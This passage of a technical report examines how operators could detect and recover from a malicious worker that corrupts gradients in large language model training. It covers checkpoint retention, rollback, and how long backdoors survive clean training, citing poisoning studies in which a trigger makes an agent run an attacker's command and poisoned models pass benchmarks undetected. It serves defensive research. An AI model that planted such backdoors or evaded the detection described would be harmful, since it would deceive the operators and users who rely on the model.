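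Altered software that runs on every machine would also defeat tests that compare machines with each other. If all of them make the same wrong calculation, their hashes match. Megatron would get the same result on a second GPU and accept it as correct, and SCOUT would find complete agreement. Zheng and colleagues fall back on comparing the suspects with machines known to be healthy, but that doesn't help if the healthy machines run the same altered program. A separate trusted version of the program, like the one TTrace uses to find software bugs, would be a better reference.

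ByteRobust can return a job to an earlier version of its code, which resolved 12 of 175 incidents in one large production job and 14 of 125 in another. All of these appear to have been ordinary engineering problems. A rollback would also remove a recent malicious change to the same code, but not one that had been there from the start or one in a component that the rollback doesn't revert, such as a driver.

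The spare machines can have the same weakness. ByteRobust installs their software in advance and checks that they are healthy before they join the job. If an attacker has altered the software image or can log in to the whole pool, each replacement may be another corrupting worker. An operator who suspects this could build the replacement from a separately verified image and give it new credentials. If wrong gradients still come from the same position in the job, the cause is probably something the old and new machines share. If they stop, the old node may have been the problem, but the attacker may also have noticed the change and paused.

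## Would restoring an earlier checkpoint undo the damage?

Removing a corrupting worker leaves its past errors in the weights, so the operator will usually want to restore an earlier checkpoint too. This undoes the damage completely if the operator can identify a checkpoint from before the first corrupted update, its optimizer state is also clean, and the cause is removed before training resumes.

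Restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't stop the damage from recurring if its cause is still present. In the ByteDance case where engineers started ten runs from one checkpoint, six spiked because the defective GPU was still in the cluster. A corrupting worker would also continue after a restart, and the attacker might learn from the rollback how large an error triggers the alarm. With PaLM, Google restarted from before a spike and skipped some data, but that wouldn't help here because the same machines would still be in use.

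### How far back the checkpoints go

Suppose a job saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and keeps the latest 20. A worker starts sending wrong gradients at step 40,000, and the operator finds out at step 55,000. The oldest checkpoint is then from step

$$55{,}000 - 19\times 500 = 45{,}500,$$

so all 20 contain corrupted updates. Without an older copy, the operator has to start again and loses all 55,000 steps. If an archive still holds the checkpoint from step 39,500, the loss is 15,500 steps. If the archive holds only one checkpoint in every 5,000 steps, the operator has to return to step 35,000 and loses 20,000 steps, because the checkpoint from step 40,000 already includes the first wrong update.

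Keeping the latest $K$ checkpoints, saved every $s$ steps, guarantees that at least one is clean only if the detection delay is shorter than $(K-1)s$, which is 9,500 steps here.

Keeping checkpoints longer takes a lot of storage, but a sparse archive takes much less than a full one. MLCommons, an industry group that runs computing benchmarks, gives typical checkpoint sizes for four models. The table applies these sizes to the example at step 55,000.

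| Model size | One checkpoint | Latest 20 | Latest 32 (back to step 39,500) | Latest 20, plus one in every 5,000 steps | All 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 105 GB | 2.1 TB | 3.4 TB | 3.0 TB | 12 TB |
| 70 billion | 912 GB | 18 TB | 29 TB | 26 TB | 100 TB |
| 405 billion | 5.29 TB | 106 TB | 169 TB | 153 TB | 582 TB |
| 1 trillion | 15 TB | 300 TB | 480 TB | 435 TB | 1,650 TB |

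The sparse archive takes less space than the latest 32 checkpoints and reaches back almost to the start of the run, but the operator may have to repeat up to 5,000 more steps. For the trillion-parameter model, the archive adds 135 terabytes. MLCommons estimates that training such a model on 100,000 accelerators would write more than 14 petabytes of checkpoints a day, so the archive would be about 1% of one day's writes.

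Default checkpoint settings differ widely. AMD's *Checkpoint management*, a guide to the company's training software, lists TorchTitan settings that save every 500 steps and keep the latest 10 checkpoints once the user turns checkpointing on. These settings cover a detection delay of less than 4,500 steps. The Megatron settings in the same guide save only every 20,000 steps, so the operator in the example would have to return to step 20,000. OLMo-core's *Source code for olmo_core.train.callbacks.checkpointer*, part of an open training library, saves a permanent checkpoint every 250 steps and by default deletes only temporary ones. The K2-Horizon team's practice of keeping one checkpoint every 5,000 steps would also have left a clean copy.

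A fixed number of recent checkpoints covers less time as clusters grow, because larger clusters fail more often and operators save more often to avoid losing work. Mazzie (2026), in *Take a Break*, a presentation from the memory manufacturer Micron, estimates that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs needs 2,000 to 2,500 checkpoints a day. The latest 20 would then cover about 12 minutes. At the longer interval that MLCommons assumes, they would cover about half an hour. ByteRobust saves at every step. Saving this often helps after a crash but not after an attack that the operator discovers days later. Operators can cover both cases by combining frequent saves to fast local drives with less frequent ones to durable storage, as AMD recommends.

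Most of a checkpoint is optimizer state, which accounts for 13.2 of the 15 terabytes in MLCommons' largest example. An operator could therefore shrink the archive by almost 90% by keeping only the weights. To resume from such a copy, the operator would restart the optimizer's running averages from zero and raise the learning rate gradually. This should set training back only slightly, because the averages depend mostly on recent gradients. At the K2-Horizon settings, a gradient's contribution to the slower average falls to $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, of its original size after 100 steps. But the resumed run would no longer reproduce the original bit for bit, so the operator couldn't use it to check which of the original steps were correct.

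### Finding the last clean checkpoint

The loss curve is a poor guide to when the corruption began. Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a training run by 1% or 10% and compared the loss with that of an unmodified run. The difference was below 5% at first and became harder to see as training continued. On a GPU with a real fault, wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. Restoring the last checkpoint before a loss spike may therefore bring back a model that is already corrupted.

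*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes the same problem in federated learning, where participants train on their own data and send updates to a central server. The server may be unable to roll back to a clean model because it doesn't know in which round the attack began.

If the operator has identified the node, a checkpoint from before that node joined the job can't contain its errors. Restoring that checkpoint is safe and requires no analysis of the training curves, but it discards a lot of training if the node joined early. If the node was there from the first step, only the starting weights are clean.

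With deterministic training and a full archive, the operator can find a later checkpoint to restore. Trusted machines start from one archived checkpoint, repeat the steps up to the next, and compare the result with the stored copy. A mismatch shows that something went wrong in that interval. If the worker sent wrong gradients at every step once it had begun, the operator can use binary search to find the first bad interval among 110 with seven replays, a total of 3,500 steps. If the worker acted only occasionally, this search could miss an earlier attack, and the operator would have to check every interval before the one the search found.

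SDCHunter restarts jobs from what Zheng and colleagues call the latest verified checkpoint. But comparing two model copies that both load a checkpoint can't verify it, because both copies would start with any errors it contains.

### Loud faults and quiet ones

If the fault is immediately obvious, repeating the latest step may be enough, as in Altenbernd and Wiesner's test. When Zheng and colleagues injected faults, monitoring the gradient norm revealed them after an average of 109 steps, monitoring the loss after 127, and SDCHunter after three. With a checkpoint every 500 steps, a fault detected this quickly would usually corrupt at most one checkpoint. But these averages can't include undetected faults, and monitoring the loss and monitoring the gradient norm each missed more than 80% of the faults.

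Zheng and colleagues also estimate what happens when a GPU's fault disturbs the loss less often. The table gives the compute used as a share of the compute for a full training run.

| How often the fault visibly changes the loss | Expected steps | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining cost | Debugging cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
| 10% | About 10 | At most 1 | 0.020% | 0.29% |
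| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.110% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | At least 1 | 1.510% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | At least 10 | 1.510% | 290% |

The researchers say the estimates are optimistic and the real overhead was much higher. The last retraining figure looks especially low, because the first three rows fit a fixed overhead of 0.01% plus 0.001% per repeated step, which would put 10,000 repeated steps at about 10% of the run.

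When a hardware fault takes a long time to detect, it is often because errors were rare, so the corrupted checkpoints may contain few of them. But if an attacker sends a small error at every step, ten corrupted checkpoints could contain thousands of wrong updates that all push the model in the same direction.

Sometimes there is no clean checkpoint to restore. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), which summarises Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), describes a 3-billion-parameter model that was weaker than expected after training on a trillion tokens. Workers that shared the same layers should have had different random seeds but all had the same one. The developers had to restart the whole run. This was an accident, but a worker that corrupted training from the first step would also leave the operator without a clean checkpoint.

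### Would more clean training remove it?

An operator without a clean checkpoint could exclude the worker, keep training and hope the damage fades. This may work for general damage, which the honest workers' gradients counteract. Most loss spikes in the fault experiments faded this way. The repair takes training time, though, and one of Ma and colleagues' fine-tuned models scored zero because its spike came too close to the end of training.

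Honest gradients provide little direct correction to a backdoor whose trigger rarely occurs in ordinary text. At the K2-Horizon flagship's settings, weight decay would leave about 82% of a change in the weights after 20,000 steps. Ordinary training could still weaken the backdoor by happening to change weights it depends on.

Most evidence on how long backdoors last comes from poisoned training data. In the most recent test, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with up to 4 billion parameters from scratch. The poison made up 0.1% of the training text and taught the models to run an attacker's command on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. The researchers then turned the models into computer-using agents with three stages of clean training. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if at least one of 32 attempts produced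 the command.

| Success of the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model | Trigger that occurs in ordinary use | Rare trigger |
|---|---|---|
| After training on example conversations | 92.0% | 13.1% |
| After training on preferred answers | 91.3% | 13.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | 92.7% | 10.5% |

With the more effective trigger, the final success rate was 13.1% in the smallest model, 51.9% in the middle one, and 92.7% in the largest. Three sizes are too few to predict the result for a frontier model, but the trend gives no reason to expect larger models to forget more easily.

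The backdoor was also hard to detect before the clean training began. Its success rate was low in the base models because they hadn't yet learned the format of a conversation, and it rose after the first clean stage. The poisoned base models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a model without poison. An operator who restored and tested a checkpoint from before the clean training could easily have concluded that it was clean.

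In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Some backdoors made the model switch to another language or to capital letters, and others made it repeat a fixed sentence. Twenty steps of clean training, or about 84 million tokens, left the backdoors intact. Another 20-step run included some text in which a normal continuation followed one of the triggers. This removed the backdoor for that trigger and sometimes weakened others. Teaching an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to ignore the trigger for German also suppressed the backdoor for French.

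Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of removing an attacker's backdoor too. The developer wouldn't need to know the attacker's trigger. But backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of other kinds, so the method can't guarantee that an unknown backdoor is gone.

Longer clean training has more effect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, resumed pre-training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They then trained it on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, a little over 1% of the model's full training. The backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed into the data. One backdoor faded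 faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. An operator therefore couldn't use an early decline to predict when a backdoor would be gone.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested four kinds of attack on models with up to 7 billion parameters in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. When 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models were trained as chatbots.

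A worker's wrong gradients might change the weights differently from poisoned text, and the effect might fade faster or more slowly. In the Gensyn study, however, the backdoor came from a malicious worker, and it still worked about 60% of the time after safety training.

### Repairing the model from stored updates

Methods from federated learning are designed to remove a participant's influence without repeating all the training. The simplest method subtracts the participant's past updates from the final model. *FedTrident* (2026) does this for a model that classifies road conditions.

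Subtracting the bad updates from the current weights is only approximate, because later training has changed the weights in response to them. Suppose one update moves a weight from its best value of 0 to 1, and honest training then removes a tenth of the remaining error at each step. After 20 steps the weight is at 0.12, so subtracting the original 1 moves it to −0.88 and makes the model much worse. Subtraction is more accurate for changes that honest training doesn't correct, which may include a backdoor. With AdamW, the operator would also have to work out how far each wrong gradient moved the weights, since the optimizer rescales it together with the other workers' gradients.

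Cao and colleagues take the later reaction into account. Their method, FedRecover, starts again from the initial model without the malicious participants, but estimates most of the honest updates instead of computing them. If $g_t^i$ is the stored update from participant $i$ in round $t$, the estimate is

$$\hat g_t^i = g_t^i + H_t^i(\hat w_t - w_t),$$

where $w_t$ is the poisoned model from that round and $\hat w_t$ the model under repair. The matrix $H_t^i$ describes how the update changes with the weights, and the server approximates its effect from earlier rounds. The correction is essential. When Cao and colleagues simply reused the old honest updates, the resulting models did little better than guessing.

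The participants still compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, in every tenth round after that, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormal. In one test with handwritten digits, 40 of the 100 participants were malicious and their backdoor worked every time. FedRecover and full retraining both reduced its success rate to 1%, but FedRecover saved honest participants 88% of the computation and communication.

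That saving leaves out the server's work. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Update-Based Federated Unlearning for Poisoned Model Recovery*, measured the total time of several methods on handwritten digits, with 20 participants, six of them malicious. Their method, FAUN, averages each malicious participant's last ten updates and adjusts the result to make it as harmful as possible on a small clean dataset. It subtracts this from the model over ten rounds while the honest participants continue training, then trains normally for another 40 rounds. Two other methods in the test, FedEraser and Crab, retrain from scratch, using stored updates as a guide.

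| Method | Backdoor success after repair | Accuracy on clean images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAUN | 0.5% | 97.3% | 124 s |
| FedRecover | 0.5% | 90.4% | 744 s |
| FedEraser | 1.1% | 91.8% | 490 s |
| Crab | 0.8% | 93.7% | 338 s |
| Full retraining | 0.3% | 97.8% | 406 s |

FedRecover took longer than full retraining and produced a less accurate model. In a company's own cluster, moving work from the participants to the server would save nothing by itself, because the company pays for every machine.

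Storage is an even bigger obstacle. FedRecover needed at most 200 gigabytes in its tests. In a run with 1,000 copies of a 375-billion-parameter model, storing every gradient for the 15,000 corrupted steps in the example would take about 11 million terabytes. FAUN needs only a few recent updates from the malicious participants, but an operator who doesn't yet know which worker is malicious would have to keep them for every worker, which would take 7,500 terabytes at ten steps each. FAUN also assumes that a malicious participant keeps pushing the model in roughly the same direction, so its latest updates may be a poor guide to an attack that changed over time.

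All of these tests used small classifiers, and FAUN's only text test involved sorting news articles into four categories. Even if such a method worked on a large language model, the operator would struggle to confirm that a backdoor with an unknown trigger was gone. In the example, returning to step 39,500 removes the corrupted updates even if no one finds the trigger. It requires repeating 15,500 steps, or about 3.4% of a run as long as the K2-Horizon flagship's.
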